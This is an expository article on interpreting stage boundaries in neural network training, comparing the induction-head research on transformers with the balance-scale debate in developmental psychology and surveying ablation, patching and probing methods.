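# Qualitative and quantitative change at the stage boundaries of neural network training

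## What a training stage boundary is and the two ways to read it

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, in small steps until the network does its task well. Researchers often divide a training run into stages. A stage boundary is the training step at which some method separates one stage from the next, usually because a measurement of the network levels off or bends there. At that step, the network may have gained a new computation, or its output may have come to depend more heavily on a computation it already had. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes of mechanism.

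### Predicting the next token

Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The loss at one position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p is one half, and about 4.6 nats when p is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over a large amount of text, and the loss curve plots that average against training time. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. To find out what the network could do at a given moment, they in practice test the nearest checkpoint.

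The simplest way to predict the next token is to use only the current one. For example, "Barack" is often followed by "Obama". Bigram statistics, which record how often each token follows each other token, give the best possible prediction for a model that ignores everything earlier. A model that has learned common n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) longer than two can use more of the preceding text, but it still relies on those particular runs having appeared in training.

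Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Most layers contain several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position up to and including that one. It weights each of these positions in proportion to exp(q · k), apart from a scaling factor, so a closer match between query and key gets more weight. Then it adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

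The number of attention layers limits what a transformer can compute. With none, the vector at each position holds only the current token, so the model can do no better than bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues found that a transformer with one attention layer also learns rules of the form "A … B C", where an earlier token A raises the chance that C follows B. These rules still amount to a large lookup table.

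### How an induction circuit works

A second attention layer allows a more general rule that applies to any combination of tokens. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out a computation, and the induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate its effect with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "The Dursleys" occurs several times and splits into the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys".

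Suppose the model has already processed one "The Dursleys" and has now reached the "D" of the next one. The circuit works as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one just before it. At the earlier "urs", it attends to "D".
2. The head copies what it finds into the vector at its own position. The vector at the earlier "urs" now also carries the information that "D" came before.
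3. In the second layer, an induction head computes its query from the current token, the new "D", and its keys from the records that the previous-token head left.
4. The query for "D" matches the key at the earlier "urs", because the record there contains "D". The head puts most of its attention on that position.
5. The head copies the token at that position to the output, which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

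After "urs", the same steps lead to "leys". The five-step division follows *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), which assigns the first two steps to the previous-token head and the other three to the induction head.

The shifted key matters because a search for "D" would only find the earlier "D", while a search for whatever came after "D" finds the answer. A single layer cannot normally do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the earlier continuation and the current token initially have no information in common. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each head built its key from a learned mixture of the current and previous positions' keys, which supplies the shift directly. One-layer models then gained an ability to benefit from long contexts that they otherwise never developed.

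Because the rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, it works on random sequences that no bigram table could cover. It also makes characteristic mistakes. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice in the passage, "Potter" becomes harder to predict in the first "Mrs Potter", because the circuit raises the probability of "D". Olsson and colleagues saw the loss on "Potter" rise during the same stretch of training as the loss on "leys" fell. Opposite changes like these identify a mechanism better than a general improvement would.

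Transformers can also reach the same result another way. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a variant in which a first-layer head attends from the new "D" to the old "D" and passes on the old one's position. A second-layer head then uses that position to find the token to copy. Two networks, or one network at two checkpoints, can therefore make the same predictions with heads that do different jobs.

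### Drawing the boundaries

Researchers place stage boundaries in two main ways. One uses a loss inflection, a bend in the loss curve such as the start or end of a sudden drop. In the language models of Olsson and colleagues, the curve has a small bump between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads appear in that window. The gain from context, measured as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, rises from under 0.15 nats before the window to about 0.4 after it.

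The other way uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number that is higher when the loss constrains the weights more tightly near their current values. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of a small language model, smoothed the curve, and put a boundary at each plateau, where the curve is momentarily flat. Four of the five resulting stages coincided with changes they could interpret, beginning with bigram statistics and ending with the induction circuit. They found no significant change in the fifth.

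Neither method measures a computation directly. The loss curve averages over a very large number of predictions, and the LLC is a single number for a whole set of weights, so identifying what changed at a boundary requires interpretation.

### New computation or stronger use

On one reading, a boundary marks the point where a new computation appears. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) takes this view of transformers trained on sequences of algebraic facts. The loss drops and plateaus in the same order across training runs, and the paper matches this pattern to discrete skills. The model first learns to predict the "=" signs and commas, and soon afterwards learns that combining two elements of a group always gives another element of that group. Later mechanisms emerge more gradually, so the match is less clear for them.

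On the other reading, the network already had the computation, and the boundary marks the period when its influence grew fast enough to notice. A steep fall in the loss does not rule this out. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a theory of a simplified attention mechanism. As a control parameter varies, attention shifts from spreading evenly over the context towards copying a particular token. This shift is what physicists call a crossover, a rapid but smooth change in which nothing switches on at a definite point, and it can still produce a visible drop in the loss. The theory does not follow a training run step by step, so it applies to training curves only by analogy.

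Even this example fits the strengthening reading poorly. Copying gains influence while evenly spread attention loses it, so the balance between the two changes. Other cases fit neither reading. A function can survive while the heads that perform it change, or a head can stay active but perform a different function. Distinguishing these cases requires six categories of change.

| Kind of change | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
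|---|---|---|
| New computation | A route from input to output has no measurable effect | The route has a measurable effect |
| Strengthening | A route has an effect | The same route has a larger effect |
| Reweighting | Several routes have an effect | The same routes do, in different proportions |
| Turnover | Some parts carry a function | Other parts carry the same function |
| Repurposing | A part does one thing | The same part does something else |
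| Removal | A route has an effect | The route has lost it |

The induction circuit in a small transformer is the standard example of a new computation, because before it forms, no route carries the token that followed an earlier "D" to the output. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a study of three language models with about a billion active parameters each, gives a possible example of an existing computation strengthening. In one of the models, OLMoE, Xu switched off a group of heads that stand out as induction heads only later in training. This lowered accuracy on an artificial copying test by 1.7 percentage points at the earliest available checkpoint and by 4.3 points at the end of training. The evidence is only suggestive, because the early drop is small and Xu gives a standardized comparison with randomly chosen heads only for the late one.

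Reweighting occurs in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. In the account Barez and colleagues summarize, a general solution grows while the network still relies on memorization, and performance on unseen examples jumps once that solution dominates.

Xu's results show turnover more clearly in another of the models, Pythia 1B. Switching off three early induction heads lowered the copying test score by 10.2 points at the checkpoint where the circuit first appeared. By the end of training, switching them off did not lower the score, because other heads had taken over the copying. In repurposing, heads that start out as induction heads later come to encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, saw many heads change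 in this way and none change in the opposite direction. Removal happens in some networks trained on artificial data. Barez and colleagues describe networks that learn to use examples in their input and then lose that ability, answering instead from associations stored in their weights, while the training loss keeps falling.

These labels apply to a particular route or part, so several can apply to one boundary. Grokking ends with both a shift in balance and the removal of the memorized solution. An induction circuit can be a new route even if its previous-token head was already functioning. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads of the future circuit began to read from and write to a common part of the residual stream before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. "No measurable effect" also depends on the measurement, so a more sensitive test at an earlier checkpoint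 can show that an apparently new computation was already present and only grew stronger.

### Choosing which checkpoints to inspect

The distinction helps researchers decide which checkpoints to examine. The Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each model size, and working out the circuits in even one network takes a lot of computing and researchers' time. Xu examined ten checkpoints per model. Researchers could use stage boundaries to choose such a sample, by inspecting the network just after each boundary and assuming that little happens in between.

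If a boundary marks a new computation, the later checkpoint needs a fresh analysis, including tests for behaviour that nobody had reason to test before, because an analysis of the earlier checkpoint could not have described a route that had no effect yet. If the boundary marks the strengthening of an existing route, the earlier description probably still holds and needs only a new measurement of the route's strength. In that case, the better time to look was before the boundary. This matters most to people who hope to act during training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that studying the course of training lets developers step in while it is under way, for instance by adjusting the data before a model has firmly memorized sensitive material. A boundary that only marks the strengthening of an existing route is a late signal for that purpose.

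Turnover and repurposing cause a different problem, because they may not show up in behaviour. A monitor attached to three particular heads would keep producing readings after those heads had stopped performing the task. Xu found that screening for induction heads very early in training recovers about two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit, but also picks out strong heads that later drop out. A list of parts therefore needs rechecking at later checkpoints, even when test scores have not changed.

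The assumption that little happens between boundaries is also weak. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that a network can gain individual skills abruptly while its overall loss curve stays smooth. These gains become visible only when researchers split the loss by type of example. Barez and colleagues note that most such changes are too small to bend the overall curve. A smooth stretch of the curve is therefore poor evidence that the network's computations stayed the same.

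## The question in developmental psychology and the balance-scale networks

Developmental psychologists faced the same problem with children. A child who starts giving a new kind of answer may have gained a new way of thinking or may be making more use of an old one, and researchers can observe little besides the answers. From the late 1980s, some psychologists trained small neural networks that passed through similar stages, which extended the dispute to systems whose every connection they could inspect.

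### What counts as a qualitative change

In the best-known stage theory, Jean Piaget's, a child's abilities stay relatively stable within each stage. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, separate two predictions that Piaget made about the passage between stages: behaviour changes discontinuously, and the child acquires qualitatively new knowledge. John Flavell's 1971 analysis of the stage concept also distinguished qualitative change from abrupt change, and he doubted that the abilities typical of a stage develop abruptly. A child could take months to master a new procedure, or could suddenly start using an old one more often, so a jump in behaviour does not by itself show that the child has acquired new knowledge.

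Critics attacked both predictions. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) argues that most stage models only describe how behaviour changes with age, without explaining it. According to Raijmakers and Molenaar, Brainerd also argued that nobody can test for a discontinuity, because a continuous acceleration looks the same. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to the idea of new knowledge. He held that learning means forming and confirming hypotheses, so a learner can only combine concepts it already has, and only added resources could make it more powerful.

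Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar answered Brainerd in 1992 with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump when conditions change smoothly. Their cusp model has one behaviour, x, and two conditions, a and b. In the standard form of the model, x changes at the rate a + bx − x³ and comes to rest where that rate is zero. If b is negative, each value of a has one resting point, and x follows a smoothly. If b is 3, x has two stable resting points for every a between −2 and 2. As a rises, x creeps up the lower branch to −1. At a = 2 that branch ends, and x jumps to 2. When a falls again, x stays on the upper branch until a = −2. This behaviour yields testable signs, known as catastrophe flags:

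- **Sudden jump:** a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour.
- **Bimodality:** scores cluster around two values.
- **Inaccessibility:** few or no scores fall between the clusters.
- **Hysteresis:** the switch back happens at a lower value of a than the switch forward.
- **Divergence:** the two clusters move further apart as b grows.

Hysteresis is the best answer to Brainerd, because a steep but smooth dependence on *a* gives the same result whether *a* is rising or falling, but the cusp model describes a jump without specifying what causes it.

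In the 1990s Robert Siegler, who studied children's problem solving, proposed a different account, called overlapping waves. Children in transition have several strategies at once and switch between them, while the probability of choosing each one gradually shifts. In the terms used for networks, this is mostly reweighting, and transformers trained on simple random sequences can also hold competing strategies side by side. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, point out that this is a special sort of gradual change, because each strategy remains a separate, explicit rule. They instead use continuity to mean that the child's sensitivity to some feature of the problem is itself a matter of degree.

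### Siegler's four rules

The balance-scale task, devised by Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, became the main testing ground. A child sees a scale with weights on pegs at various distances from the centre and predicts which side will fall or whether the scale will balance. The correct method is to compare torques, the number of weights multiplied by their distance. In 1976 Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules and designed problems on which the rules give different answers. In one problem, three weights at distance 2 on the left face three weights at distance 4 on the right, so the right side falls. In another, the right side has only two weights at distance 4, but it still falls because its torque is 8 and the left side's is 6.

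| Rule | How the child decides | Three weights at 2 against three at 4 | Three weights at 2 against two at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Compares only the number of weights | Balance | Left falls |
| II | Uses distance only when the weights are equal | Right falls | Left falls |
| III | Considers both, but guesses or muddles through when they conflict | Right falls | No fixed answer |
| IV | Compares torques | Right falls | Right falls |

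Only a minority of adolescents and adults use Rule IV. Most of the dispute concerns the step from Rule I to Rule II, because the evidence for a true discontinuity looked strongest there.

Thomas (2009) recounts the debate over whether these rules cause children's behaviour or merely describe it. Children tend to answer by a more advanced rule when the two torques differ greatly. Rule II as Siegler stated it cannot explain this, since a child either uses distance or does not. Defenders of rules replied that the effect exists only at extreme differences, but Schapiro and McClelland dispute this.

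### How McClelland's network passed through stages

James McClelland's 1989 network, which contains no rules, has 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights and each possible distance on each side. Of the four hidden units between the inputs and outputs, two receive only weight information and two receive only distance information. Two output units, one for "left falls" and one for "right falls", each produce a value between 0 and 1. The network's answer counts as "left falls" if the left unit's value is above 2/3, "right falls" if it is below 1/3, and "balance" if it is in between.

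Training adjusted the connections slightly after each problem. In Schapiro and McClelland's version, the training set held all 625 possible problems plus nine extra copies of each one with equal distances, 1,750 in total. The designers used the extra copies to build in children's early reliance on weight, by making weight the more useful cue. They concede that it is uncertain whether children rely on weight for that reason.

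Small adjustments can still produce plateaus and rapid transitions. In a simplified model, the distance route is a chain of two connections with strengths u and v, so its effect on the output is uv. A learning step changes each strength in proportion to the other, u by ηev and v by ηeu, where η is the learning rate and e is the remaining error. If u and v are equal, uv grows at the rate 2ηe·uv. Because this rate is proportional to uv itself, the effect grows slowly at first, then speeds up, and levels off as the error shrinks.

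The scoring thresholds make the change look sharper. The output value is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the total input to the unit, and it passes 2/3 when z passes about 0.69. If the weights are equal, only distance contributes to z. Contributions of 0.3 and 0.6 give outputs of 0.57 and 0.65, which both count as "balance", as under Rule I. A contribution of 0.8 gives 0.69, and the answer becomes "left falls", as under Rule II. In this simplified picture, the distance route was already affecting the output throughout the Rule I stage, so the boundary marks the strengthening of an existing route.

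### The catastrophe tests

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, replicated the simulations of 1989 and a related set from 1991. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was the usual name for such networks.) They applied tests derived from catastrophe theory and found no evidence of stage transitions in the networks' performance. Because analogous tests on children had found such evidence, they concluded that these networks could not reproduce stagewise development.

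Schapiro and McClelland later ran the 1989 design through a test that Brenda Jansen and van der Maas had given to 314 children aged six to ten, and the results show where the design falls short. The test for hysteresis has nine problems with equal weights, in which the difference between the two distances grows step by step and then shrinks. A child who begins to answer correctly as the difference grows, and stays correct as it shrinks, shows a sudden jump. A child who reverts, but at a smaller difference than the one that prompted the switch, shows hysteresis. A child who switches forward and back at the same difference shows the Maxwell pattern, which graded sensitivity to distance would produce without any discontinuity.

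| Pattern | Children (314) | 1989 network (560 test sessions) | Extended network (1,680 test sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Maxwell | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The 1989 network did show bimodal scores and a partly empty middle range. These two flags are weak evidence of a discontinuity, since a system that spends most of its training near one plateau or the other will produce them even if it crosses the gap smoothly. The two flags recorded as zero could not have appeared, because the experimenters froze the connections during testing and the network had no randomness. A given problem therefore always got the same answer, whichever way the series was moving.

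The children's data are ambiguous too. Divergence did not appear. Nine children also showed the jump pattern in a control series where the distances never changed, so repetition may account for some of the 26 jumps in the main series.

### A test for rule-like learning

The 1996 study also included an experiment on how the networks learn, which Raijmakers and Molenaar (1996) describe separately in *An Experimental Test of Rule-like Network Performance*. It uses four stimuli that vary in shape and colour, for example round or triangular and white or black. The learner might first learn that round is correct whatever the colour. Then the experimenter changes the correct answers without warning. In a reversal shift, triangular becomes correct. In an extradimensional shift, white becomes correct whatever the shape.

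A learner that stores a separate association for each stimulus should find the extradimensional shift easier. The white round shape stays correct and the black triangle stays wrong, so only two of the four associations change, while a reversal changes all four. A learner with a concept such as "shape matters" should find the reversal easier, because it can keep the concept and swap the answers. According to the psychologist Tracy Kendler, animals learn the extradimensional shift faster and humans over six learn the reversal faster.

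Raijmakers and Molenaar ran this test on networks of the balance-scale type, varying the number of hidden units and the connections into them. Most learned the extradimensional shift faster. One small design showed no difference, but its trial-by-trial results matched the associative prediction and the results of four-year-olds. In a variant where the retraining fitted both shifts equally well, the networks' later answers mostly matched the extradimensional one, as rats' choices do. Raijmakers and Molenaar concluded that the networks formed stimulus-driven associations without the concepts that a rule requires.

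This is good evidence about how such networks relearn, but only indirect evidence about the Rule I to Rule II boundary, because the networks were learning a different task. A network could respond to distance in a new way after the boundary and still relearn shapes and colours by association. Raijmakers and Molenaar deliberately chose a behavioural test because they wanted to compare networks with people, and nobody can examine a human brain in as much detail as a network.

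### The reply from McClelland's side

In response to the catastrophe tests, Schapiro and McClelland added two features to the network that operate only during testing. One is random noise in the hidden units. The other is a gain for each pair of hidden units, a number that multiplies their input and so acts like attention to weight or to distance. After each problem, the network's graded output becomes a definite answer (0.83 and 0.21 become 1 and 0, for instance), and the gains shift to bring the next output closer to such an answer. The extended network produced both missing flags at rates not far from the children's.

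Schapiro and McClelland argue that this happened without a real discontinuity. Most of the network's sudden jumps began at a distance difference of two, which a slight rise in an existing sensitivity would explain. Changes in score over the session were also usually small. On the test given before and after the series, Rule I earns a score of 1 and Rule II a score of 4. Of the network's sessions that began at 1 and improved, 89% ended at 2 or 3, compared with 57% for the children. A substantial minority of the children who improved from 1 therefore went straight to Rule II or beyond, and Schapiro and McClelland allow that a few may have used explicit rules.

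The reply weakens the flags as proof of a discontinuity, but it relies on a mechanism that the 1989 network lacked. The flags came from feedback within a test session, while the connections stayed fixed, so they are weak evidence of how gradual learning changed the network during training.

A broader reply is that small weight changes may add up to a new kind of response, and the critics agree. Raijmakers and Molenaar used this idea against Fodor in 2004. They studied a network that sorts inputs into categories and gradually varied how far its inhibitory connections reached. At some settings a single unit stayed active and represented the whole category, while at others several units stayed active together and the category could be spread across them. The network worked differently even though nothing had been missing at the start. Gradual weight change is therefore compatible with either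 a qualitative or a quantitative reading of a stage boundary.

### Why the answers could not settle it

Models that work very differently inside can give the same answers. In 2003, Hedderik van Rijn and colleagues built a model that either retrieves the fact that the distances differ or ignores distance completely. With suitable settings, it also produces the hysteresis, jump and Maxwell patterns, so those patterns alone could not settle whether it was better than Schapiro and McClelland's network. A closer fit to the children's data might have favoured one, but nobody had fitted this model in detail when Schapiro and McClelland compared the two.

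Newer networks did not resolve the matter. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt, in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena*, used an algorithm that adds units as the network learns, and reported a better fit to children's stages than earlier models. Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, tested this algorithm again and used latent class analysis to sort the networks' answers into groups. The networks learned some of the rules people use, acquired others that nobody had seen in people, and apparently never mastered torque. Latent class analysis assumes that the answers come from a limited number of distinct types. Schapiro and McClelland reject the method because whether distinct types exist is the point in dispute.

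Even if a network answered every torque problem correctly, its answers would not show whether it multiplies weight by distance. Comparing two products is equivalent to comparing the sums of their factors' logarithms, so the network could get every answer right by adding signals for the logarithms of weight and distance.

In *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model*, Dawson and Zimmerman (2003) trained a network on the balance scale and then analysed the representations it had developed. An analysis of a trained network shows how it solves the task, but the dispute was about what changed during training.

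A direct test would have been easy in McClelland's network, because all distance information passes through two hidden units. Researchers could have switched those units off at successive points in training and measured how far the graded output moved, without first converting it into one of three answers. If the output already moved in the right direction during the Rule I stage, the step to Rule II strengthened an existing route. The Maxwell patterns suggest that this happened in the network, since in 91 of 560 sessions it answered correctly at large distance differences and "balance" at small ones. No comparable test was available for children.

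## Interpretability tests that tell a new computation from a stronger one

Researchers can switch off parts of a language model, just as they could have switched off the distance units in McClelland's network. A made-up example shows what this adds to the loss curve. Suppose a model predicts the next token in two ways. It has a table of bigram statistics, and it has a copying route that works like an induction circuit. The model gives the correct token the probability

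p = (1 − g) × table + g × copy

where g is the weight on the copying route.

In model S, the table gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the copying route gives it 0.9, and g is 0.05. The model therefore gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0545, for a loss of 2.91 nats. Model N has the same loss with g at 0, because its better table gives the correct token 0.0545. At the stage boundary, g rises to 0.82 in both models and both losses fall to about 0.3. The two loss curves look the same, but setting g to zero at each checkpoint distinguishes the models, because before the boundary this raises the loss of S and leaves the loss of N unchanged.

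| Model | Loss before | Loss before, g set to 0 | Loss after | Loss after, g set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.91 | 4.61 | 0.30 | 4.61 |
| N | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0.29 | 2.91 |

Before the boundary, the copying route was already lowering S's loss by 1.70 nats, so the boundary strengthened an existing route. In N, the route had no effect until the boundary, which makes it a new computation. Telling the two cases apart requires the early checkpoint, because switching off the route after the boundary hurts both models. As Biderman and colleagues point out, most circuit analyses examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

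### Ablation

A real network has no single number g to set to zero. Researchers instead ablate a part, which means removing its output and measuring how the predictions change. The simplest method replaces the output with zeros, but later layers may rely on the part's average output, so zeroing can do damage that has little to do with the information the part carries. Other methods substitute the average output, or the output from some other input (resampling). The choice of method can decide the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which the results of zeroing and resampling the same neurons disagree completely. A comparison across a boundary therefore needs the same ablation methods on both sides, preferably more than one.

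Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the text breaks off just before the recipient's name. The next word should be "Mary", but early in training the models give "John" a higher score. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, well below chance, while its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Dahiya and Blondin picked out a set of heads that seemed responsible and replaced each head's output at the last token with its average over sentences in which no name occurs twice. This removed the information the head had taken from that particular sentence without inserting another name. On sentences with new names and wording, the score of the right name relative to the wrong one rose by 0.80 in this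 model, and by 0.29 and 0.38 in two larger ones. These heads had been making the answers worse, so a researcher who looked only for damage after ablation would have missed them.

Ablation also misses a route when another can substitute for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two parts each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off only one part doesn't change the output.

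Ablation can cause two mistakes at once when a network develops a second route to the same answer during training. Suppose route A forms early and route B forms at the boundary. Ablating A ruins the answer before the boundary but has no effect after it, so A seems to have been removed, although it works exactly as it did. Ablating B alone has no effect at either checkpoint, so the new route goes undetected unless A is ablated too. Large networks have many such backups, and researchers can't test every combination of parts, so an ablation with no effect is weaker evidence than one with a large effect.

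### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a network (the numbers that part produces for a given input) with its activation from another run. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one that lacks the cue for the right answer. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the network needs that part, and putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the part is enough to restore the answer.

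Ablation and patching can disagree. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), replacing a transformer's second-layer attention with its average left performance on one copying task largely intact, yet patching clean information into that layer restored the answer. The first layer already supplied the answer, so the second layer was able to do the task but wasn't needed for it. A successful patch at an early checkpoint may therefore reveal a capacity that the network does not yet use. Ablation at the same checkpoint would show whether the output depends on that capacity.

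Path patching replaces the signal along a single connection. In an induction circuit, a researcher can take the previous-token head's output from a run on different text and feed it only to the induction head's key. If copying fails, that connection carried the information. This comes closest to testing for a new computation, because it measures the connection between the heads as well as the heads themselves.

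The method's results still depend on which corrupted input the researcher chooses, because a path will seem to do nothing if the cue it carries is present in both the original and corrupted inputs. Patching can also create combinations of activations that never occur on ordinary inputs, and these can activate a "dormant pathway" that the network does not normally use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over this problem, in which defenders of one patching method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That is not enough for studying stage boundaries, where researchers need to know whether the network was using the pathway at the time.

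### Attention scores and probes

Attention scores take much less compute. For example, researchers can compute an induction score for every head at every checkpoint. They give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measure how much attention weight the head puts, from each token in the second copy, on the token that followed its counterpart in the first.

The score only correlates with the computation, because it measures where a head reads, not what the head writes or whether later layers use it. A head can therefore have a high score and no effect on the output. The score also has no sign, so a head that copies the wrong name can have the same score as one that copies the right name. Barez and colleagues trace the debate over whether attention patterns explain a model's behaviour back to 2019.

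A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the copying route in model N already computes its estimate of 0.9 before the boundary, while g is still 0. A probe on that route would find the copied token even though the output does not depend on it. The boundary would still mark a new computation, since no route reached the output before, but most of the machinery would already have formed. Probes are useful for detecting this kind of preparation, but without an ablation they could lead a researcher to classify N as a case of strengthening.

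### Patching between checkpoints

Researchers can also move activations or weights from one checkpoint to another. Dahiya and Blondin studied a head that lowers the score of the repeated name in the finished models. At the early checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model, this head put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated name and contributed almost nothing directly to lowering its score. They copied the head's final weights into the early checkpoint of each of three models, which recovered between 35% and 68% of the total improvement that training brought to the score gap between the names. The rest of the early network could therefore already use the head's output, and a good part of the later improvement came from this one head.

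This kind of transplant shows where the change is but not whether the computation is new or only stronger. For example, putting the later value of g into the early checkpoint lowers the loss of both S and N to about 0.3. The case for calling the name-lowering head new depends on it having almost no effect at the early checkpoint.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the researcher transplants weights or activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes transplanting weights from cross-model activation patching, in which both models receive the same input and one model's activations replace the other's. An activation from the later network includes the effects of all the preceding layers in that network. Transplanted weights have to work with whatever inputs the early network supplies, so their success is stronger evidence that the early network lacked only that part.

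A failed transfer of activations between checkpoints is harder to interpret, because the two checkpoints may encode the same information differently, and any foreign activation may disrupt the run. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by measuring the effect of each patch relative to a transfer between the same checkpoints on an unchanged input. The patches, which should change the carried digit in a sum, favoured the predicted digit in 42.2% of cases at both checkpoints. This gives no sign that further training changed how the model represents the carry. However, the test used only 15 pairs of problems and could have missed a representation spread over more tokens or layers.

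In some settings, researchers can also hold the activity of one part of a network fixed while training continues (clamping), express the network's output as a mixture of known strategies, or train a crosscoder, which learns a shared set of features for several checkpoints.

### Strengthening after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of data. These tests are easy to try on fine-tuning because researchers have the complete model from before and after. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, short texts that place seven objects in seven labelled boxes, and asked it what one of the boxes contains. Guessing would be right 14% of the time, and LLaMA-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, and a third, fine-tuned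 on user conversations, reached 67%.

Path patching on 300 examples, followed by pruning, gave a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. The first group gathers information about each stretch of text, the second works out the position of the right object, the third passes that position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to find and copy the object. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, LLaMA-7B still scored 66%. The same 72 heads alone scored 65% in the conversation model and 73% and 72% in the arithmetic models, while random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less.

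The original circuit gained six or seven of the sixteen points that arithmetic training added. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of about 175 heads, which roughly contained the original one. Further patching indicated that each group of heads did the same job in every model. In the last experiment, Prakash and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B and an arithmetic model on the same input and transferred the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic model to LLaMA-7B. With the outputs of the object-copying heads, LLaMA-7B reached the arithmetic model's full accuracy.

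Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. The evidence is strong for the original 72 heads, because the researchers tested the same circuit before and after fine-tuning and compared it with random circuits. It is weaker for the hundred or so additional heads. Removing all heads outside the circuit did not reduce LLaMA-7B's accuracy, so by that measure the additional heads had no effect before fine-tuning, unless the circuit compensated for their removal. If computations are counted by algorithm, fine-tuning strengthened an existing one, but some of the individual routes may be new. The choice of task also favoured the result, since a model that already scores 66% must have some working mechanism to enhance.

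### Rewiring after a change of training method

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) looked for the opposite outcome in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from those before it. A masked diffusion model fills in blanked-out tokens over several steps and can use text on both sides. The study compared two seven-billion-parameter autoregressive models with diffusion models that other researchers had made from them by further training. It compared Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA.

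Kong and colleagues used four tasks. In the name task and a task about choosing a later year, the preceding text determines the answer. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and infilling asks for a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. For each model and task, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed, kept the top 1,000, and counted how many a pair of models shared. They also computed the average layer at which the contribution was concentrated.

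| Task | Shared connections, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Average layer, before → after | Shared connections, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | about 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | about 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | about 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | about 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | about 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | about 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | about 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | about 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

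The depth figures fit the idea that tasks that need the whole sequence have moved to earlier layers. The overlap figures fit it less well, since Qwen2.5 and Dream share more connections on infilling than LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA do on the name task. Overlap also depends on how the method is applied. When Kong and colleagues corrupted the name task differently, the Jaccard overlap (connections in both lists divided by connections in either) was 0.39, compared with 0.19 and 0.09 before. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that circuits found with the same gradient method change markedly when the prompts are paraphrased.

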